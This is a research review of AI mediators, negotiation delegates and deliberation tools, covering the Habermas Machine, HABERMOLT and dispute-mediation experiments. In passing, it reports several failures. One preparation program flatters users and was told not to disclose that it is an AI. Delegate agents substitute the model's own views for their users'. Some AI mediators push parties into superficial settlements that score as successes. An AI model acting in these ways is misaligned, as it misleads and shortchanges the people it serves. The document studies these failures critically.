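# Using AI systems to help people reach and enforce agreements

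## What stops people from reaching and keeping agreements?

An agreement is a set of promises that two or more people, organisations or states make because each expects to do better with it than without it. Many agreements that would benefit everyone involved are never reached, and others collapse after they are signed. Researchers have begun to build AI systems that might reduce these failures. Some look for terms that all sides can accept, and others bargain for one side, carry out promises automatically, check compliance or judge disputes. Most recent systems use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to read and write ordinary language.

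The problems that stop people from reaching and keeping agreements are much older than AI. Finding and discussing terms takes time and money. Parties can gain by hiding or misstating some of what they know. A promise that suits someone today may be worth breaking next year. The other side may be unable to prove the breach, and the two may sincerely disagree about what they promised.

### The room for a deal

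A farmer wants to sell a second-hand irrigation pump to her neighbour. A dealer has offered her $6,000, so she will not accept less. The neighbour can order an equivalent pump for $9,000, so he will not pay more. These are their fallback options, meaning what each is left with if the talks fail. Any price between $6,000 and $9,000 is better for both than their fallbacks, and that interval is the bargaining range. The joint gains are the total benefit of the deal to both parties, compared with no deal. Here they are $3,000 at any price, and the price only determines how they are split. At $7,000, she gains $1,000 and he gains $2,000. Both farmers want the sale, but she wants a higher price and he wants a lower one. Much of the trouble in bargaining comes from disputes over price that prevent a sale both sides want.

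The same arithmetic holds when the alternative to agreement is violence. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war costs both of them something. In his example, two sides dispute $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 is better for both. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> (as fractions of the prize), both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything, provided that the parties can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling.

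Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational states fail to reach agreement, private information and the inability to commit, and both also apply to farms and firms. He deliberately sets aside leaders who misjudge their situation through bias and leaders who start wars whose harms fall on other people, although he thinks the latter are very important in practice. Ordinary negotiators also lose their tempers and represent their own side badly, and a mediator may help them in ways unrelated to private information or commitment.

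### Terms that nobody finds and facts that nobody discloses

Even honest parties have to find a deal before they can make it. Economists call the expense of finding, negotiating and drafting a deal transaction costs, and Ronald Coase made them central to the study of bargaining. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) illustrates his view with a paper mill and a water treatment facility that want to use the same river in conflicting ways. Because the two can identify each other, they can meet, list the possible remedies and find the cheapest, perhaps a new filter at the mill. Two parties can do this in one conversation, but fifty households on the same river make 1,225 pairs, each with its own conflicts to settle. When transaction costs exceed the joint gains, the parties make no deal, even if everyone behaves well. For example, a lawyer's fee of $3,500 to draft the contract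 would prevent the sale of the pump.

Private information, which one party has and the other lacks, can prevent agreements even when the parties can negotiate without expense or effort. Suppose the neighbour does not know whether the dealer offered the farmer $6,000 or $8,000, thinks the two equally likely, and can make only one offer. If he offers $8,000, the farmer accepts in either case, and he saves $1,000 against the mail-order price. If he offers $6,000, he saves $3,000, but only if the dealer's offer was low, so his average saving is $1,500. The low offer is better for him on average, but half the time it loses a sale that would have left both of them better off. Fearon's states face the same trade-off when they decide how much territory to seize, because seizing more gains them more if the other side gives way but also makes the other side more likely to fight.

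If a higher answer brings a higher offer, the neighbour learns nothing by asking her what the dealer said, because she will answer $8,000 whatever it was. Fearon proves a general version of this for announcements that carry no expense or risk for the speaker. He allows for exceptions, such as parties who deal with each other often enough to want a reputation for honesty. In his historical example, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" on 18 July 1914. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would gain by issuing it whether or not it was true.

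Parties can also have a reason to withhold facts that would help their case. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. Had the Russians known this too, they might have made the concessions Japan was asking for. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and revealing the war plan to support those claims would have ruined the plan. Lawsuits go to trial for similar reasons, and Fearon remarks that research on pre-trial settlement exactly parallels his own. In his example, two sides dispute $100 and fighting costs each of them $20. If both are sure they would win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and $100 is not enough to give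 both sides that much in a settlement.

An AI system that both sides trusted with secrets could help with part of this, because each could tell it the truth without the other finding out. It might have heard the war plan without passing it on. But confidentiality doesn't make lying less tempting. The farmer still gains by falsely telling the system that the dealer offered $8,000. Economists have proved that in some ordinary trades, no procedure can remove that temptation without also preventing some deals that would benefit both sides.

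### Promises that it later pays to break

Now suppose nobody is hiding anything. Two farms draw water from the same aquifer, an underground layer of rock that holds water. Each can limit its pumping or overdraw. If both limit their pumping, each earns 3 units of profit. If both overdraw, the water table falls and each earns 1. If only one overdraws, it earns 4 and the other earns 0.

| | Farm B restrains | Farm B overdraws |
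|---|---|---|
| Farm A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Farm A overdraws | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Farm B restrains, Farm A gets 4 by overdrawing and 3 by restraining. If B overdraws, A gets 1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining. A gets one unit more by overdrawing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore overdraw and get a total of 2, when they would have got 6 by both restraining.

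A promise not to overdraw does not change the farmers' payoffs. Even if A believes B's promise, A still does best by overdrawing. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) stress that the players already know everything relevant about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help them. They need a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents them from breaking a promise or leaves them worse off if they do. In the paper's everyday example, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind him. He would gladly let them pass if he knew that none of them would take the space, but the other drivers have no way to commit to leaving it for him.

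Neighbours usually meet again, so the prospect of retaliation next season can keep them both honest. Fearon describes a case in which repetition does not prevent betrayal. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot dies, so he cannot retaliate in the next round. A farm that would go bankrupt after one season at 0 is in much the same position.

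Promises also fail when bargaining power shifts. Fearon's model of preventive war can be illustrated with two states that dispute something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for nine-tenths of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The winner of a war keeps the stream for good, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. This year the odds are even, but from next year on the rising state would win with probability 0.8. If the declining state fights now, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the rising state will then offer just enough to match that, a tenth of the prize each year. Even if the rising state hands over everything in the first year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The declining state therefore attacks, although an equal split for ever would have given each state 5. The rising state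 would gladly promise that split, but the declining state can't rely on the promise because the rising state would have every reason to demand more next year.

Fearon stresses that the two states in this model lack trust because of their situation, not because they suspect each other's motives. Neither misunderstands the other, and neither is unusually greedy. A mediator who helps them understand each other perfectly has therefore not yet solved their problem.

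Fearon describes another possible obstacle, a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne. He doubts that it matters much, since the parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes "should really be seen as commitment problems." For example, two claimants to a throne may both prefer a lottery to a war, but the loser can still fight, so the agreement fails unless each can commit beforehand to accept the result.

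### Breaches that nobody can prove and words that nobody agrees on

Unlike states, farms are subject to a court that can compel them to obey, so a contract with a penalty clause would often solve the aquifer problem. But a court can punish only a breach that someone can prove, and a farmer can't easily see how much a neighbour pumps. When the water table drops, the cause may be the neighbour, a drought or a third farm ten miles away. A breach can also be observable but not verifiable, as when a farmer hears the neighbour's pump running all night but has no evidence to show a judge. If a breach is unlikely to be proved, the penalty hardly changes the payoffs in the table, and both farms know this when they sign.

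The contract also has to define restraint. Say the two farms agree to limit pumping "in dry years". Then a year brings a wet spring and a very dry summer, one farm pumps freely, and each owner sincerely believes they are right. They could have written a definition for every pattern of rainfall, but that would have taken weeks, spent mostly on cases that will never occur. So people sign vague terms and hope no dispute arises, or they don't sign because they expect a dispute over the wording to cost more than the deal is worth.

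### Five functions for an AI system

AI systems can take on five different functions here, and each bears on a different obstacle.

| Function | What the AI system does | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | An AI mediator helps the parties find terms but cannot impose them | The cost of finding and discussing terms; in part, private information |
| Negotiation by delegate | An AI delegate bargains for one party, its principal | The cost of finding and discussing terms |
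| Commitment | Software carries out a promise, or the penalty for breaking it | Promises that it later pays to break |
| Monitoring | An AI auditor examines one party's records and reports to another whether the first kept the terms | Breaches that nobody can prove |
| Arbitration | An AI arbitrator decides, or drafts a decision on, who is right in a dispute | Disagreement over what the words meant |

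The term AI intermediary covers mediators, auditors and arbitrators, which stand between the parties. It does not cover delegates, because they take a side. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, published in September 2026, presents a related scheme by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch. They place AI in front of a negotiator as an agent, between the parties as a mediator, or beside or behind a negotiator as a coach or support. Their scheme concerns the bargaining itself, whereas commitment, monitoring and arbitration happen mostly after the bargaining ends.

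No single function is enough for the two farms. A good mediator could get them to agree to limit what they draw, but both would then overdraw anyway. Software that fines a farm for overdrawing needs a trustworthy meter reading, and an auditor who reports that reading achieves little if the offender faces no consequences. An arbitrator needs the auditor's evidence and a way to enforce the ruling. Success at one function, however well tested, is therefore weak evidence that the whole agreement would hold.

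### Where the research programme came from

Computer scientists worked on automated negotiation for decades before anyone joined these functions into one research programme. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo prepared for a workshop in December 2020, made the case for doing so. Dafoe and colleagues complained that AI research had focused too much on games such as chess, go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. In a rough count, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics were to work on such games, against 2 per cent for economics papers. They proposed studying four capabilities instead: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Their programme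 covers both machines that cooperate with each other and machines that help people cooperate, but only the latter concerns agreements between people. They also warned that skill at cooperation can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

In October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and convenes work in this field, published an account of a research retreat. It named mismatched incentives, limits on communication and lack of trust as obstacles to cooperation between people that AI might help overcome. The participants advised starting with low-stakes uses and moving to higher-stakes ones as the tools prove reliable.

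Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) contains the most concrete plans so far. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI systems to help in two ways. They can process far more material than human negotiators, which would make bargains among many parties manageable. Sufficiently secure systems would also let people share sensitive information with an intermediary without fear that it spreads. The sketches are ordered roughly from most to least achievable, starting with quick facilitation of group decisions, followed by automated negotiation and cheap arbitration, and ending with confidential monitoring.

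## Can an AI mediator help a divided group find common ground?

Human mediators often work by caucus, speaking to each participant in private and then proposing something that everyone might accept. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind, does this in writing. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the machine tried to write a short statement that the whole group would endorse.

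### From private opinions to a group statement

Each member first writes a paragraph of opinion in private. An LLM reads all the paragraphs and generates 16 candidate group statements. A smaller model then predicts how each member would rank the 16, based only on what that member wrote. The program treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats this simulated election to produce several statements, which the real members then rank.

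The winning statement goes back to the members, who criticise it in writing, again in private. The machine uses the critiques to generate revised statements, and the members rank these too. Finally, each member chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind LLM. The designers trained the statement writer further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the predictor on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke into pairs: this person preferred statement A to statement B. The predictor gives each statement a score *r* for each member, and the scores translate into probabilities by a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

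*P*(member prefers A to B) = *e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Sorting a member's scores from high to low gives the predicted ranking.

### An election among three farmers

Suppose three farmers discuss whether their water district should limit pumping. Ada wants a firm limit, Ben wants none, and Carla would accept one in a drought. To keep the example small, let the machine generate only three candidates:

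- X: limit pumping every year.
- Y: limit pumping in drought years.
- Z: set no limit, but publish every farm's meter readings.

| Member | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Z | Y | X |
| Carla | Y | X | Z |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Ben and Carla prefer Y to X, and Ada and Carla prefer Y to Z, so Y beats each rival two votes to one and wins.

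Larger groups can produce a circle. In a group of seven, for example, X might beat Y by 5 to 2, Y beat Z by 5 to 2, and Z beat X by 4 to 3. The Schulze method rates each chain of victories by its narrowest win. X reaches Z through Y with at least 5 votes at every step, while Z's win over X has only 4 votes, so X finishes ahead of Z. X also finishes ahead of Y by the same reasoning, so it wins. The method also keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

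Ada, Ben and Carla now read statement Y. Ben complains that nobody has defined a drought year, so the machine writes a revision that ties the limit to the water level in a public monitoring well. If the three prefer the revision to the original, it becomes the group's statement.

The designers ran ablations, tests that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), credits the simulated election, meaning the predictor and the vote count together, with contributing most to high endorsement. The small predictor also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task. Google has replaced that model several times since, so the gap may have closed, but the result suggests that a model that writes fluently also needs a good estimate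 of what each member will accept.

### Results with real groups

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

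The machine did modestly better than motivated amateurs, but no professional mediator took part and the comparison left out the critique stage. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The machine's speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds and the humans took several minutes.

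The critiques helped. Across three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. To test whether people simply like a text better after working on it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine generated some of the new statements without using them. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

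Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the share of members on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, in 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

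To test whether learning what others think is enough to bring people closer, the researchers had 372 participants read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Division did not fall, though this control is imperfect because these participants also skipped the critiques. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the group converged by a similar amount, so the benefit may come from any good mediator who works by caucus. An AI system would still make that benefit much cheaper to provide.

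Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. The groups again became less divided, and on five of nine questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. The sessions also lacked the expert witnesses and fact-finding that a normal citizens' assembly would include.

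### How much of the minority view survives

A mediator that maximises approval could just write down what most members already think. To check whether the machine did this, the researchers used software that turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for a plain "no" and a plain "yes", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce a statement's position on the line.

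If the minority's position is −1 and the majority's is +1, a statement at +0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, because 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the initial statements gave it a weight of 0.29. After the critiques its weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement in this example to +0.28. According to the designers, the initial statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision accommodates the objection.

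The members themselves, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. So a group can end with a statement that gives dissenters more than their proportional weight, but with fewer dissenters than it started with. The measure is also rough, because an opinion's place on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in people's stated positions. A statement could sit at a fair point on the line and still leave out the argument the minority cared about most.

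### Larger groups and absent members

Mediation by caucus is attractive mainly because, if it works for five people, it might also work for five hundred. Fifty households on a river would not have to bargain pair by pair, because an AI mediator would need only one written opinion from each. LLMs could take in about a thousand times more text in 2025 than in 2022, so the amount of reading is no longer the obstacle. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement acceptable to a thousand people might be too bland to mean much, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected opinions people had really given.

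They propose doing this in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements in clusters of ten, and finally merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statement at every level. They have not tested this, and the outcome would depend a good deal on the seating. Suppose 300 residents oppose a plan. If three sit at every table, every table's statement will probably lean towards the majority, and the next layer will receive a hundred similar statements. If the opponents instead fill 30 tables of their own, 30 of the statements will contain their case.

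Fairness also depends on how accurately the LLM predicts each member's preferences. LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election would then count votes that these people would not have cast. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

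Organisers already run large collective dialogues on simpler platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, where participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups participants who vote alike and highlights points of consensus and division. Tessler and colleagues think these platforms capture little of the reasoning behind a vote, and suggest building an AI mediator into them.

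All of these systems need people to take part, and some may not want to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. However, they were reacting to the idea without having seen what such a system writes.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, intended to let people take part in deliberations without attending. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps a written memory of the user's views and deliberates on their behalf. The agent periodically reviews the open topics and joins those it judges it has enough information on. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything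 their agent wrote, and they get a weekly email about the action that looks most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The agents' opinions were more alike than they should have been if each agent was expressing a different person's views. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, where 1 is an exact match in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

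Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more developed views. Still, the agents most likely filled gaps in their knowledge of their users with whatever the underlying LLM tends to write on the subject. When such agents agree, part of the agreement may come from the model rather than from their users' views.

### Whether this counts as deliberation

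Members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to each other. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that this removes what makes deliberation valuable. In his account of deliberative democracy, citizens give each other reasons in public and may change what they want as a result. The machine instead takes in private opinions and searches for the text that will please the most people. He adds that its designers misread Habermas, who thinks people should enter a discussion open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and who calls consensus "unattainable".

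According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as speakers, and that people should be able to contest how a system represents them. The technology philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra points out in *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM) that the Habermas Machine experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another. He fears a "consensus machine" that finds acceptable wording without addressing the underlying conflict.

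The designers reply that common ground need not mean a single shared opinion. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members can endorse it because they think the process was fair. The designers also argue that people who write privately feel less pressure to please the group. In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

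This answers the objection that the machine forces agreement better than the objection that nobody exchanges reasons, but it is incomplete even on the first. The machine can write a statement that sets out where members disagree, but its designers trained it to win endorsement, so it will offer such a statement only when it predicts that members will like it. On the exchange of reasons, Tessler and colleagues concede that participants may miss out on trust and empathy. They think this loss matters more in conflict resolution than in settling the text of a document, and they leave open whether an agreement can last without them.

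How much this objection matters depends on the use. Three farmers who need a pumping rule may not mind that they skipped a conversation, but two communities with a history of violence probably should, because they will have to rely on each other long after the mediation ends.

### Endorsing a statement and agreeing to act

Endorsing a statement in these experiments had no consequences for the participants. They discussed national policies that they had no power to decide, and someone who endorsed a higher minimum wage did not have to pay it. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. The machine relies on members writing what they think, but a farmer who expects the statement to become a rule has a reason to exaggerate her objections.

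The designers describe common ground as a set of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and as a starting point for later negotiation or decisions. They do not claim that the machine produces agreements in the full sense. Members could accept "we should protect the aquifer" in this way without promising anything. Even a sincere promise would not change the incentives, and each of the two farms on the aquifer would still earn more by overdrawing.

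A statement also becomes harder to endorse as it becomes more useful. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten Habermolt deliberations. Two LLMs judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and whether a policymaker could draft policy from it, and no method was best on both measures. LLM judges are fallible, but the example of the farms shows why a trade-off is likely. Both owners can easily endorse "limit pumping in dry years". They could enforce a clause that sets a pumping limit for each farm, names the meter and fixes the fine, but they would probably argue over every number in it.

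## Can an AI mediator help two parties settle a dispute?

Two people in a dispute have more at stake than members of a Habermas Machine group, who could disagree and lose nothing. One has accused the other of a wrong, the other denies it, and they may end up in court. A human mediator may help them avoid that, but a session in a Washington, DC small-claims case can last up to three hours, according to DC Courts' *Small Claims Mediation*. That is a lot of skilled work for a dispute over a few hundred dollars, and an AI mediator could do it far more cheaply.

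*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) outlines how mediation usually goes. The mediator explains the process and builds trust, hears both sides, sorts out the issues, and helps the parties refine possible solutions until they agree or give up. This involves calming people down and finding the reasons (interests) behind their demands (positions). For example, a shopkeeper who refuses a refund may care less about the money than about a bad review that puts off customers. Once the mediator knows this, she can propose a trade.

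### How a trade raises joint gains

Suppose someone buys a basketball jersey online and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the listing was clear and refuses a refund, so the buyer posts a bad review. Each side divides 100 points between the refund and the review to show how much each issue matters to them. The buyer gives 70 to getting the refund and 30 to keeping the review up. The seller gives 20 to avoiding the refund and 80 to getting the review removed.

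| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, review stays | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, review removed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No refund, review stays | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Refund, review removed | 70 | 80 | 150 |

The totals assume that a point is worth the same to both people, but the trade is better for both even without that assumption. If they tossed a coin and the winner got their way on both issues, each would get 50 points on average, and both do better than that by exchanging the refund for the review. If the seller had also put 70 points on the refund and 30 on the review, every outcome would total 100 and there would be nothing to gain from a trade.

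Negotiation researchers call the room for such trades integrative potential. One way to measure it is to compare the two lists of points, *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller:

Integrative potential = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| × |*s*|)

Here *b* · *s* is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's points times the seller's points, or 70 × 20 + 30 × 80 = 3,800. The length of a list, |*b*| or |*s*|, is the square root of the sum of its squares, about 76.2 for the buyer and 82.5 for the seller. The integrative potential is therefore about 0.40. It is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and 1 when each cares only about issues that don't matter to the other.

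### An experiment with 164 sellers

Early research tested what an AI mediator would write, without showing it to anyone in a dispute. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) gave an LLM and human annotators 50 written disputes and had people rate the results blind. The raters judged the LLM's choice of intervention at least as good as the human's in 62 per cent of cases, and its messages in 84 per cent. These ratings don't show whether the messages would help people settle a real dispute.

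In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in live disputes. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the jersey dispute and added two issues, apologies and a bad review the seller had posted about the buyer. Sellers divided 100 points among the four issues and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they valued. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited from the same website, and the rest had none. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

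The human and AI mediators had the same instructions and could see how each side had divided its points. In the AI condition, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to the parties.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47.3%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human | 50 | 29 (58.0%) |

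The differences are not statistically significant (*p* = .53) and could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the gap between AI and human mediators would need to be about 19 percentage points to be significant. The AI mediator may still help people settle, but this experiment could detect only a very large effect.

There was more evidence that the AI calmed people. Another LLM scored the emotion in every message from 0 to 1. The seller's negative emotion fell significantly, from 0.24 before the AI mediator's interventions to 0.18 after them. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. But when Hale and Gratch had people score 50 of the same messages, the LLM's scores correlated moderately with theirs for anger (0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The finding is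 most credible for anger, but the difference between conditions in anger by itself fell just short of significance (*p* = .07).

Anger can prevent a deal even when the parties are close to agreeing. In one dispute handled by a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned a jersey, and the buyer agreed. They then argued about the seller's review and an apology until the seller said the buyer was more trouble than he was worth, and the talks ended.

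The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. AI mediators suggested a trade at 38 per cent of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. One human mediator told the parties only that "something else will have to be given up", while one AI mediator offered them two packages to choose from. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove or update her review and give a 20 per cent store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates.

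It is less clear whether these suggestions produced better deals. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew with integrative potential, as it should if the AI is good at finding trades. The result was marginal for the two sides' combined points (*p* = .056, against the usual threshold of .05), significant for the seller's points, and not significant for the buyer's. The test left out disputes with no mediator, and it doesn't show that AI mediators raised joint gains on average. Walking away counted as zero points, so part of any advantage could also come from making more deals rather than better ones. Many disputes may have offered little to trade. A seller with average priorities would have had an integrative potential of only about 0.08 against this buyer, though individual sellers varied widely.

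The set-up also limits the results. GPT-4o, an older LLM, always played the buyer. Over half of the disputes without a mediator ended without a deal, compared with about one in five in an earlier collection of jersey disputes where people played both roles. Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed mediation, but an LLM buyer may be stubborn in different ways from a person and may respond differently to another LLM's proposals. The human mediators were novices, and sellers settled no more often with them than without a mediator, so they were a weak baseline for the AI.

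Both kinds of mediator also received information that a real mediator has to work to obtain. People may not tell an AI their true priorities, and they may not know them very well themselves. When sellers restated their priorities after the dispute, their answers correlated only moderately with their earlier ones (0.58 on average).

### Preparing one side for the negotiation

In pre-mediation, a mediator talks privately with a party before the parties meet, and can learn that party's priorities. Many mediators don't have time for this. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive preparation in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases.

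One program that helps people prepare to negotiate uses separate LLM modules to infer the user's priorities and mood, write the next message, check that message before the user sees it, and summarise the conversation for a human mediator. In the program's first study, 38 students prepared to negotiate with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty did this by talking to the program for eight to ten minutes, and 18 by talking to a human mediator.

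Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts. The program's estimates of students' preferences had 36 per cent less error than the human mediators'. Bergen and Kraus call these mediators professional but don't describe their experience. They told the program not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, so a service that discloses this might earn less trust.

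The program was too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. After talking to the program, students rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them less important (by 0.36). A party who cares more about every issue after preparation has less they are willing to give up in exchange for something else. Flattery is a plausible cause of the difference, but the groups were too small to establish this.

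For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the program to challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see the matter differently and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the checking module stricter, and it rejected 22.2 per cent of messages, up from 2.6 per cent. Affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent. Students still became more confident as negotiators, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The second study had no human mediators for comparison. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so it is unclear whether the students were better prepared or only felt that way.

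### Mediation with simulated parties

Real mediations are confidential and slow to arrange, so researchers also test AI mediators on LLMs that play the disputants. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to turn 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation into structured dialogues. Many of the cases involve neighbours, employers or families, and on average a case has three or four parties. In the benchmark built from these dialogues, an AI mediator gets up to 20 turns with simulated parties, and another LLM judges whether they have resolved the dispute.

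The models' success rates ranged from 54 to 91 per cent. A model that Wei and colleagues had trained on their own data scored highest, and most of the others were small or old, including GPT-3.5, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Two models specialised in law were among the worst, partly because their generic answers stalled the conversation.

The benchmark also measures whether each party's attitude improves. It places parties in one of four ordered states and counts how many steps they move. If one party moves two steps and another doesn't move, the mediator scores 1. Even the best models scored only about 1. Wei and colleagues wanted this measure because they had seen AI mediators steer parties to superficial agreements that left some of their claims unanswered, and the LLM judge counted these as successes. Training a mediator to maximise its settlement rate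 risks teaching it to do the same, and parties rushed into signing might well be back in dispute within a month.

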